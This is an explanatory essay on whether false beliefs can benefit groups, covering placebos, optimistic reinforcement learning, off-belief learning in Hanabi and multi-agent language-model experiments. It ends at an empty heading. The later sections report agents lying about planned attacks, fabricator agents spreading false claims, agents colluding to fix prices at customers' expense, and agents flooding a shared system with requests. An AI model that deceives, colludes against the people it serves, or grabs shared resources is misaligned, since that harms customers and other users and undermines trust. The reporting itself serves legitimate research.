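An open-label placebo is one that patients know to be a placebo. In some trials for conditions such as irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain, patients who took open-label placebos reported more relief than patients who received no extra treatment. The researchers typically told the placebo group that placebos can help even though they contain no drug, which gave these patients a reason to expect relief without a false belief about the pill. But patients also knew which group they were in and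 judged their own symptoms, so the trials are open to the reporting problem that affects no-treatment arms.

Partial disclosure can weaken a placebo effect. Turi and colleagues cite research in which the effect was stronger when people were sure they were getting a real treatment than when they thought they had a 50% chance of getting one. In the experiment by Kloft and colleagues, only 27 of 64 people said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, but the small gain in speed did not depend on how much they had believed. This suggests that the gain did not require a firm false belief, although the experimenters asked about belief after revealing the deception, which may have affected the answers.

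In the ten-player game, the benefit of false beliefs disappears if everyone learns the truth at once. Cooperation in the coordination dilemma, however, stays high after players learn the truth, much as an open-label placebo, which patients know is a placebo, may still bring relief.

A fair test of a beneficial false belief therefore needs two comparisons, one with the belief removed and one with an attempt to get the same benefit without it. The table applies these comparisons to several cases and reverses them for the pessimism trap, where the belief does harm.

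| Case | Comparison without the false belief | Comparison with a true belief or a suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo pill | No pill | The same pill, openly described as a placebo |
| Doran's pseudo-agents | Agents without pseudo-agents | Agents that know where the fatal zone is |
| Overestimated cooperation | Newcomers who know the true level | A pledge that takes effect once enough people sign |
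| Bulletproofing spell | Threatened villages without the spell | Villages that pay their defenders |
| Pessimism trap | Agents who see only their own hints | Agents who share all their hints |

The first comparison corresponds to the no-treatment arm of a medical trial. A placebo trial can randomly assign individual patients, but a test of a collective misbelief must assign whole groups, because members of the same group affect each other's results. The experiment by Turi and colleagues divided 80 people into five groups of 16. If 80 people instead played a public goods game in groups of ten, they would provide only eight independent observations.

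## Reinforcement learners trained on false assumptions

Experiments with many groups of people are expensive, but computer scientists can train hundreds of teams of agents and change a single assumption in the training. Some have found that cooperating agents do better when their training includes a false assumption about their teammates.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to prefer the actions that have paid best. In a common method called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth. After receiving a reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

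Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)).

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, a reward of 11 raises an estimate from 5 to 5.6. In tasks with several steps, the agent also counts the estimated value of the situation it reaches next. It sometimes explores by choosing an action other than the one it currently rates highest.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied teams that learn this way. In their climbing game, one agent picks a row of a payoff table, the other a column, and both receive the payoff in that cell. The agents do not know the payoffs in advance.

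| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Second row | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Third row | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, both agents choose roughly at random. Against a random partner, the first row gives an average reward of −6.33, the second −5.67 and the third 1.67. The third column is also the best column on average. Both agents therefore come to prefer their third action and get 5, although 11 is available. Neither has misjudged its partner, because the first action is a bad choice while the partner behaves randomly.

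In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, one agent later discovered that switching to its second action raised the payoff from 5 to 6. The other then switched to its second action too, which raised the payoff to 7. They stayed there because an agent that changes its action alone gets at most 6, and they could reach 11 only if both switched at once.

An agent with accurate estimates will choose the first row only if its partner chooses the first column more than about 61% of the time, assuming the partner splits its other choices equally. For the agent choosing columns, the figure is about 65%. As in Morsky and Akçay's coordination dilemma, the best outcome is an equilibrium, but agents who judge each other accurately may never reach it from a bad start.

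### Judging actions by their best result

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed an optimistic form of Q-learning. An agent raises its estimate when it receives a higher reward than before and ignores lower rewards. In the climbing game, the update becomes

Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r).

The estimates for the three rows rise to 11, 7 and 5, and those for the columns to 11, 7 and 6. Both agents choose their first action and get 11.

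Each agent values an action as if its partner will respond as well as possible. This assumption is false while the partner is exploring. Once both agents have settled on the first action, it is true except when one of them explores, so it works like a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, compared several methods over 500 trials each. Optimistic learners found the payoff of 11 in every trial, while ordinary Q-learners found it in 16% of trials, even with a carefully tuned exploration schedule.

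Optimism doesn't help agents choose between equally good outcomes. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game gives a reward of 10 if both agents choose their first action or both choose their third, but imposes a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third. An optimist rates both actions at 10. Agents that explored according to best-case values alone did poorly in this game. Agents that also considered how likely their partner was to choose the matching action reached a reward of 10 every time.

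Lauer and Riedmiller solved the problem by adding a rule that an agent keeps its current choice until another action has a strictly higher estimate. Both agents receive their first reward of 10 at the same time, so both stick with the combination of actions that produced it. In Matignon and colleagues' trials of the penalty game, optimistic learners with this rule succeeded every time, even with a penalty of 100.

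### Why random payoffs mislead optimists

An optimistic learner ignores low rewards, whether they result from a partner's exploration or from bad luck. Suppose the payoff of 7 in the climbing game is replaced by an even chance of 14 or 0. After receiving 14 once, an optimistic learner values its second action at 14 from then on. Both agents choose that action and average 7, when they could have received 11 every time.

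Training can make a partner more reliable, but it doesn't change the odds of a gamble. Matignon and colleagues tested a version of the game in which this payoff was random but still averaged 7. Optimistic learners found the best combination in only 7% of trials.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is less optimistic. It uses the learning rate α when an estimate rises and a smaller rate β when it falls. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places it between ordinary Q-learning, which it becomes when β equals α, and Lauer and Riedmiller's method, which it approaches as β approaches 0 and α approaches 1.

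The next table shows roughly where an agent's estimates settle when α is 0.1. The first three columns of estimates are for the original climbing game with a partner who chooses at random. The last column is for a separate gamble with an even chance of 14 or 0.

| Rate for decreases (β) | First row | Second row | Third row | Gamble worth 7 on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary) | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | 7 |
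| 0.05 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 12.7 |
| 0 (fully optimistic) | 11 | 7 | 5 | 14 |

When β is 0.05, the agent values the gamble below a guaranteed 11, but the partner's random choices still make the third row look best. When β is 0.01, the agent prefers the first row but overvalues the gamble. Matignon and colleagues noted that the right β depends on how much the other agents explore. Their hysteretic learners succeeded in 82% of trials when one payoff was random, but in none when all payoffs were random.

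Lenient learning reduces the optimism over time. In the version that Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, developed, each action has a "temperature" T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses that action in a one-step game. The agent always learns from a reward that is at least as high as its estimate. It learns from a lower reward with probability

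1 − e^(−1/(θT)),

where θ controls how long the leniency lasts. If θ is 1, this probability is about 2% at first, 22% after 500 uses and 95% after 1,000. The agent therefore ignores most bad results while its partners are still learning, and later estimates average rewards almost accurately. Wei and Luke compared this method with six others on 12 games, and it ranked in the top group more often than any other. They found no method that completely solved the climbing game when all its payoffs were random.

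Another approach is to estimate how far optimism is justified. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced a method that considers how often an action brings its highest reward. Matignon and colleagues refined it so that an agent values an action between its average and its highest reward, closer to the highest the more often it occurs. The gamble pays 14 half the time, so the agent values it halfway between its average of 7 and its highest reward of 14, at 10.5. If the partner reliably chooses its first action, the agent values its own first action at 11 and prefers it to the gamble. The refined method succeeded in all trials with one random payoff and in 58% when all payoffs were random.

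Optimism can still help in an unpredictable task if partners' mistakes are a bigger problem than chance. Matignon and colleagues trained two simulated predators to catch a prey that moved at random. A predator could catch the prey only if the other stood next to it for support, and each unsupported attempt brought a penalty of 50. Optimistic pairs eventually made about 25 captures per trial, more than ordinary learners, while hysteretic pairs made about 40. But the optimists incurred 6,109 penalties in the last 1,000 trials, compared with 2,325 for ordinary learners. When four predators had to surround the prey and could see each other's positions only roughly, optimistic learners failed to coordinate, while ordinary learners succeeded. These averages come from only five runs per method.

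Wei and Luke cite a 2006 study by Sullivan and colleagues in which lenient learners easily reached the best equilibrium with each other but had difficulty when paired with agents that used entirely different methods.

Researchers later adapted these ideas to neural networks. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested lenient and hysteretic networks on tasks where agents had to transport objects together. The lenient networks were more likely to learn the best joint behaviour. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) extended optimism to methods that directly adjust action probabilities. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still treated optimism as one of the main existing remedies for agents that learn without observing each other's choices.

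### Off-belief learning

In the climbing game, the agents play with the partners they trained with. An agent that must work with an unfamiliar partner may misunderstand what the partner's actions mean.

Researchers often study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give a limited number of hints about colour or number to help each other play cards in the right order, and the maximum score is 25. Agents that train only with their own team often invent private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means the partner should play the leftmost card. An agent from another training run may have learned a different code.

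Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, prevented such codes by training agents to misinterpret the past deliberately. The agent treats all earlier moves as if a fixed policy, π₀, had made them, but expects all later moves to follow π₁, the policy it is learning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of an action a is

Σₛ P₀(s) × [reward from a in state s + value of continuing with π₁],

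where P₀(s) is the probability of the hidden state s, given what the agent has observed, if π₀ had made every earlier move.

In the simplest version, π₀ chooses at random. An agent told that a card is green then learns only that the card is green. It can't infer anything about why its partner gave that hint, because a random player would have been equally likely to give it whatever cards that player held. But the agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to use the information sensibly.

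Hu and colleagues first trained a separate neural network to predict a player's hidden cards on the assumption that π₀ had made the earlier moves. Whenever the learning agent chooses an action, the program draws an imaginary hand from these predictions, simulates the action and the partner's reply with that hand, and updates the agent's estimate with the result. The real game then continues with the actual cards.

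A smaller game shows why the agent must treat the past and the future differently. Alice sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light, let Bob see the animal for a payoff of −5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. If the game continues, Bob can either stop for a payoff of 0.5 or guess the animal, which gives the pair 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

Agents trained together use the light as a code and earn 10. If Alice and Bob come from separate training runs, their codes match only about half the time, so they average about 0. With off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so he would stop for 0.5. Alice therefore pays to show him the animal, and any two agents trained this way earn 5 together. If Alice also expected Bob's future moves to be random, paying to show him the animal would be a waste, so she would end the game for 1.

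Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning leads to a single policy for a given π₀, so agents trained separately should behave alike. The process can also be repeated, so that level-2 agents interpret earlier moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, and each higher level does the same with the level below it. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi.

| Training method | With itself | With a separate run of the same method | With an agent trained to imitate humans |
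|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self-play agents | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play stops agents from basing codes on interchangeable features such as card colours. Level-k agents learn the best response to an agent that reasons one step less. The earlier self-play agents had a different network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Hu and colleagues did not test any of the agents with people.

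Level-4 agents also scored 21.78 when paired with an agent that relied on colour hints, compared with 4.05 for Other-Play agents. Level-4 agents did worse than Other-Play agents when the partner relied on number hints, scoring 14.46 compared with 22.81, but that partner came from one of the Other-Play training runs.

The false assumption keeps level 1 agents from inferring anything from a partner's choices, so when paired with copies of themselves they score about three points less than the best self-play agents. Scores with separately trained and human-like partners rose when π₀ was a competent player instead of a random one. The advantage therefore comes largely from starting every training run with the same interpretation, not from assuming that partners move at random.

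Accurate uncertainty could sometimes have the same effect. If Alice knew that Bob was equally likely to use either code, she would expect to earn 0 on average by using the light if he guessed, so she would give up some reward to show him the animal. If she knew his code, she could instead use the light and earn 10. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) took a step towards this alternative by training a network to infer hidden cards from games played by several different policies and testing it on a policy it had not seen.

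Off-belief learning does not solve the climbing game. The method requires players to move in turn, so suppose the agent picking columns moves first and its partner cannot see the choice. At level 1, the second agent assumes that the first chose at random, so it picks the third row. The first agent expects this and picks the third column, and they get 5. At level 2, the second agent assumes that the first picked the third column, so it chooses the second row. The first agent responds with the second column, and they get 7 at this and all higher levels. Optimistic learners get 11 because, unlike agents trained with off-belief learning, they assume the best about each other's choices.

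### Belief or training rule

An optimistic learner in the climbing game stores only three numbers. It keeps no record of its partner's actions and may not represent a partner at all. An estimate of 11 correctly records the best reward so far and is false only as a prediction of the average reward during exploration. Saying that the agent "believes" its partner will respond well is therefore one way to describe the update rule.

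Some of Claus and Boutilier's other agents come closer to having beliefs about their partners. They count the actions they see the others choose and use the counts to predict what the others will do next. These agents also learn the value of each combination of actions, so they could discover that 11 is the best payoff. Two such agents could agree to aim for the best combination they have found, without falsely assuming anything about each other.

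In off-belief learning, one network estimates the probabilities of hidden cards, and these estimates are wrong if the real players do not follow π₀. The estimates are used to calculate training targets, while a different network chooses the actions during play. The false assumption has to be part of the training rule. Hu and colleagues warn that if an ordinary learner merely received the estimates as an input, the agents would still develop private codes.

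Whether the trained network holds a false belief depends on the criteria for attributing beliefs. The assumption built into its training is easier to identify because researchers can read it from the algorithm. The optimistic update ignores low rewards, and off-belief learning specifies π₀. They can also compare the assumption with how the partners actually behave, much as Doran could compare his agents' memories with their simulated world.

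## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, reads a description of its situation (the prompt) and replies with an action or a message. Researchers who want the agent to act on a false assumption can state it in the prompt, whereas with a reinforcement learner they have to build it into the training. The agent may act on the false statement, but that doesn't settle whether it believes it.

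None of the results below shows a group doing better because its members accepted something false. Several of the experiments could not have shown this, because they score agents on whether they get the right answer. A direct test would tell some groups something false and others the truth, then compare their earnings. For example, agents in a public goods game could read that 90% of the other players contribute when only half do.

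### A false claim about a shared resource

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly testing whether a false belief can benefit a group. In its game, agents build polluting industry, clean industry and military power, and can attack each other to steal industry. They also share a limited stock of blocks that represents the biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The prompt led agents to think that green energy creates new biosphere blocks, when it only reduces the use of existing ones.

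This misbelief could harm or help a group. In a simplified, invented version, there are 100 biosphere blocks, each polluting factory uses up one per turn, and clean factories use none. A group with ten factories of each kind exhausts the stock in ten turns. If its members think that each clean factory adds one block per turn, they expect the stock to stay at 100 and see no reason to convert the polluting factories. But the belief also makes clean factories look more valuable than they are, so the group might build more of them.

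Bhandary and colleagues report in their abstract and introduction that agents that could observe their neighbours attacked more often but preserved more of the biosphere. They also report that agents lied about their planned attacks even without permission to lie, and that agents that could see the current state of the biosphere used it up more slowly and lied less. None of these results compares misled agents with correctly informed ones, so they do not show whether the false claim helped. The last result suggests that groups misled about how the biosphere works still benefited from accurate information about how much of it was left.

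### False claims that spread and persist

The Mandela effect is a false memory that many people share, named after the mistaken memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models for a similar effect with 4,838 multiple-choice questions.

An agent first answered each question alone, then heard other agents argue for a plausible wrong answer before answering again. In the "generic" group, the other agents just agreed with each other. In the "role-based" group, five agents played different parts: one proposed the wrong answer, one invented supporting details, one stressed that everyone agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before agreeing. The agent gave its second answer straight after the discussion in some trials, and later, from a summary of the discussion's conclusions,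 in others.

| Share of wrong answers | Alone | Straight after the generic group | Later, from a summary of the generic group | Straight after the role-based group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 36.0% | 13.6% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 28.7% | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 68.9% | 57.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 44.6% | 70.3% | 88.0% | 99.7% |

All 13 models made more mistakes immediately after either kind of discussion. The one apparent benefit is in the third column, where GPT-5 made fewer mistakes than it had alone. Xu and colleagues also report that only 3% of its correct answers became wrong in this condition. It must therefore have corrected more than a third of its original mistakes. The false argument may have led it to reconsider its answer or helped it rule out an option. Either way, the improvement came from questions that GPT-5 ended up answering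 correctly, so it is not a benefit of believing something false.

The table omits a fourth condition, in which agents answered later from a summary of the role-based discussion, because the published figures for it conflict. GPT-5 reportedly got 39.3% of the questions wrong but changed only 1.7% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Even if it corrected none of its original mistakes, its error rate would be only about 19%. The figures for several other models conflict in the same way.

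Xu and colleagues measured one agent's answers under pressure from others. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows false claims through whole groups. Its agents exchange messages with neighbours, keep private memories and search a small simulated web. A few agents, the "fabricators", have instructions to promote a false claim that something belongs to a certain category. The other agents, called "honest", judge the claim for themselves.

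In each round, every agent searches the web, reads its neighbours' latest messages, says whether it accepts the claim, and updates its memory. Honest agents that accept the claim also publish an article supporting it, which other agents can find in the next round and treat as evidence. An agent may therefore read five articles that seem to confirm each other, although they all trace back to the same fabricator.

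Yu and colleagues tested ten models with 540 claims ranging from highly plausible to impossible. In the worst case, 96.0% of honest agents accepted the false claims by the final round. When the fabricators stopped posting, acceptance barely fell, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. The cult in Doran's simulation similarly outlived the agent whose mistake had started it. Countermeasures reduced acceptance from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%, but none eliminated it. Refuting the specific claim worked better than giving general warnings.

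In both studies, the false claim affects only the agents' answers. Agents gain nothing from accepting it, and the researchers count every acceptance as a failure, so these experiments could not have detected a useful falsehood. They do show that a falsehood can spread and last among language-model agents that cannot check it directly, as a useful one would need to do. In Morsky and Akçay's model, by contrast, false optimism has to survive among members who can see how much others actually cooperate.

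### Facts that no agent holds alone

A group can also fail to find the truth when its members hold different parts of it. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents stories about an object that people move from place to place. In one story, Amelia moves a turnip from a green pantry to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. No agent sees all the moves, but together they have enough information to work out where the turnip is. The agents exchange testimony, discuss it in three rounds and vote.

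Each group played its story twice, once with every agent honest and once with an agent that had seen the last move lying about it. For instance, Hannah would say that the turnip later went back to the green bottle. The researchers ran 120 stories with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, for a total of 360 runs per version. They left out the vote of the agent in Hannah's position and counted a majority when at least three of the other four agreed.

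The share of runs that ended in a majority for the correct answer fell from 72.50% with honest agents to 14.17% with one liar. The share of majorities for the wrong answer rose by about 39 percentage points, and the share of runs with no majority for any location rose by about 20. The agents referred to the honest witness about as often as to the liar, but they endorsed the liar's version much more often.

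Some of this trust may have been reasonable. Lucas can truthfully say that he put the turnip in the pantry without contradicting Hannah's claim that it was moved again afterwards. An agent that had seen neither event might have no way to refute her. Lies that invented an extra move did more damage than the other kinds of lie the researchers tried.

A further experiment with GPT-5.5 compared false information with missing information. When the agent in Hannah's position said nothing and left before the discussion, the others reached the truth in 93 of 120 runs. When it lied and then left, they did so in only 37. The group usually reached the truth without one witness's evidence, but false evidence often misled it, even though the liar took no part in the discussion.

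Yan and colleagues also added three agents that had seen none of the events. When these newcomers joined the discussion, majorities for the wrong answer fell by 90%, but majorities for the truth also became rarer, so the newcomers mostly made the group less certain.

Groups of agents can make the wrong choice even when none of them lies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the company's tests of its own Claude models on "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice. For example, four agents might have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three good things about the first candidate, and each also knows one good thing about the second that nobody else knows. Each agent therefore knows three points in favour of the first candidate and only one in favour of the second, so the first looks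 better, but the pooled facts favour the second by four to three.

Each group of four discussed such a decision and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. As in Mongin's urn example, group members can end up sharing a false belief even though each started with accurate information.

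In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent had no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but it could notice when reports contradicted each other. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, a less capable line, fell to 62%. Agents that were more suspicious in general would handle the lying scout better, but they would also be more likely to dismiss a lone colleague who holds the decisive fact. The agents in Weatherall and O'Connor's model lost true beliefs in much the same way when they distrusted honest colleagues.

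### Agents that think alike

Copies of one language model may lack the temporary disagreement that helps groups find the truth in Zollman's simulations. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a game together, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their first code branch. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Agents that shared a limited computer system all sent requests as fast as possible to try to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

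Giving the agents different beliefs, some of them false, could break this uniformity, but giving them different tasks is simpler. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, some agents each examined an assigned part of the code, while a coordinating group of 45 agents chose where to look. The group found 266 vulnerabilities, using about four times as much computation as the agents with assigned areas, which found 21. The group missed nine of those 21. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different instructions and histories, and many will run on other companies' models.

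Similarity can also make coordination easy. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, and instructed them to maximise their own profits. When the agents could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The sellers did not need a false belief to cooperate at their customers' expense.

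### Groups that do better when agents see less

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) is more relevant to the question of benefit because it measured what groups earned. Ten copies of a small model, qwen2.5:7b, played each of six games for 20 rounds. The researchers varied how many other players each agent could observe, from none to all nine. Agents could see the past actions of the players they observed, but not their earnings.

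| Game | What the players do | Group score when nobody observes anyone | Group score when everyone observes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Take a known reward or pay to try an unknown one | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum guessing | Choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | Choose a safe reward or a larger one that requires all ten | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | Keep tokens or put them in a shared pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
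| Threshold public goods | Contribute to a project that pays only after reaching a target | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Go to a bar that is pleasant only if enough others stay away | 192 | 125 |

Observation helped in the first two games, made no reliable difference in the third, and did harm in the last three, where an action that benefits the individual can hurt the group. In the public goods game, each agent had 20 tokens per round and could contribute to a pool, which the game multiplied by five and divided equally. Each contributed token therefore returned half a token to its owner and five to the group in total. The scores give more weight to early rounds and correspond to an average contribution, weighted the same way, of about 13 tokens per agent without observation and about 6 when all agents observed each other.

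Ilami and Heydari attribute this to imitation. An agent's choices followed those of the agents it observed, and in the public goods game low contributions spread more than high ones.

The agents that could not observe any others lacked information, but nothing in the game gave them a false belief. Like every agent, they learned the pool's total after each round and could divide it by ten to find the exact average contribution, but they did not know who had contributed what. They could be uncertain about each of the others without being wrong about any of them. The higher contributions therefore do not depend on agents overestimating their partners, as newcomers do in Morsky and Akçay's model.

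The result still matters for the value of accuracy, because more accurate knowledge about individual players made the whole group poorer, just as the early announcement makes Hirshleifer's farmers poorer. Someone who runs such a group could avoid this loss without deceiving anyone, by not displaying individual contributions.

A small change would turn this experiment into a direct test. In Ilami and Heydari's simplified model of imitation, an agent moves its contribution part of the way towards the average of those it observes, and part of the way towards a level θ that the game itself suggests. If all agents behave alike and the display overstates every contribution by b, their contribution a changes in each round by

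η(θ − a) + κb,

where η is the strength of the pull towards θ and κ is the strength of imitation. The contribution settles at θ + κb/η. If κ is 0.2, η is 0.1 and the display adds two tokens to each contribution, the agents end up contributing four tokens more than they would with an accurate display. Nobody has tested this prediction in the experiment, and the agents might notice that the displayed contributions do not add up to the pool's total.

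Ilami and Heydari call their finding a regularity within one population of agents, not a general law. They adjusted the games in advance until information could make a difference, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about other games. More observation did not always do more harm. In the threshold game, the score fell to 3,057 with 40 of the 90 possible links, rose to 3,572 with more links, and dropped to its lowest level with all 90.

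In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found that hiding information can also backfire. Their agents needed pieces of information from each other, lost nothing by sharing, and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 still completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would allow, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini. When the program answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so the main problem was that its agents failed to share. Hiding other agents' progress made some models less competitive but deprived other models of useful cues.

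### Cooperation that does not follow the stakes

False optimism helps a group of conditional cooperators because their beliefs about others affect what they do. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) examined whether language-model agents also adjust their behaviour to their beliefs about others. In the study's game, six players start with 40 units each and may put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps their remaining money. If it falls short, a disaster destroys all of that money with probability p.

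If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 of their 40 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) units on average, which is 36 when the risk p is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. A group therefore maximizes its average payoff by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50% and reaching the target when it is above 50%.

The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40 units each, when all six players were copies of the same model. In the last column, the prompt used neutral language and said that only the player's own cash payoff mattered.

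| Model | No risk | Risk of 10% or 90% | No risk, with own payoff stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 |

All the models except Grok 4.20 contributed almost the same amount at every risk above zero. Extreme caution might explain this, but not why four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk. The original prompt didn't give the players a goal, and adding one greatly reduced these pointless contributions in three of the four. Even with a goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed clearly more at high risk than at low risk, giving 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

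Huynh and colleagues also asked agents, outside the game, whether contributing or keeping the money would pay more. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed, but their contributions stayed the same. This is a problem for any mechanism that, like the bulletproofing spells, works through a false belief about the stakes. An agent that contributes 20 units whatever the risk would not contribute more if it overestimated the risk.

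The models did respond to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the other five players with programs that always contributed a fixed amount, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20, while risk explained very little. False beliefs about other players could therefore still affect contributions, but false optimism might reduce them. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 20 units among copies of itself but only 10.5 alongside five copies of the more generous Grok 4.20. Luna might have given less if the prompt had exaggerated how much the others would give.

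The agents were reacting to contributions they could see. A false statement about future partners might affect them less, or stop affecting them once the first round contradicted it. Most of the models tested were also smaller, cheaper versions, so other models may respond differently.

The study contains a case in which a false belief might help. Qwen3-235B agents usually contributed two units per round until the tenth and last round, when almost all gave nothing. As a result, only 2% of their groups reached the target, although every group would have succeeded if its members had repeated their previous contribution. The agents stopped because it was the last round, whether or not the pool still needed their money. If they had wrongly believed in an eleventh round, they might have contributed in the tenth and reached the target.

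Huynh and colleagues did not try this, but they found that a change of wording could lead groups of Qwen3-235B agents to reach the target without any false statement. When they deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, the agents' average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. The groups then succeeded, but they contributed far more than they needed to and earned less than before. An experiment that gave agents a false number of rounds would therefore also have to vary the wording of the true and false prompts, so that researchers could tell whether the falsehood or the phrasing had changed the agents' behaviour.

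## Whether a learned agent's beliefs can be verified

Doran could find out what his simulated agents believed by reading their memories. A trained neural network consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, adjusted by training, with no list of beliefs to read. Researchers therefore rely on what the agent says, what it does, and patterns in its internal activity, but each of these can suggest a belief that the agent doesn't hold. If no available test can separate a supposed belief from other explanations of the agent's behaviour, the belief is unverifiable, and so is any claim that a group benefits from it.

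### Choices depend on values as well as beliefs

Suppose an agent can pay a cost c to join a project. It thinks that the project will succeed with probability q if it joins, and success is worth v to it. An agent that maximises its expected utility joins when

q·v > c.

Suppose an agent must give up 4 points to join, and the true chance of success is 25%. Agent A thinks the chance is 50% and values success at 10 points. Agent B knows the chance is 25% but values success at 20. Both expect a benefit of 5, so both join, although only A has a false belief. An observer can't distinguish them by raising the number of points required, because both stop joining when it passes 5. Similarly, the simulated agents that evolved to misperceive payoffs made the same choices that well-informed agents would make if they cared about their neighbours.

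Reading an agent's memory may not reveal what it believes either. A Q-learner's estimate of an action combines the chance of a reward with its size, so an estimate of 5 could come from a 50% chance of 10 or a 25% chance of 20.

One way to distinguish the two agents is to tell them the true chance. A then expects only 2.5 and drops out, while B stays. This works only if A accepts the correction and the message doesn't also change what A values.

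Another way is to offer a choice between two bets with the same prize, one that pays if the project succeeds and one that pays with a 40% chance. The size of the prize no longer matters, so A bets on the project and B takes the 40% chance. Economists also use scoring rules that reward honest forecasts. Under the Brier score, a person who gives an event a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects 79 cents from saying so and 75 cents from claiming 90%.

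In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that such methods work on language models, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Points in a game might work better if training had rewarded the agent for earning them, but an experimenter would first have to check that the agent consistently prefers more points to fewer. Some agents may not weigh probabilities and values at all. In Huynh and colleagues' game, for example, most agents' contributions barely changed with the risk of disaster.

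### What agents report

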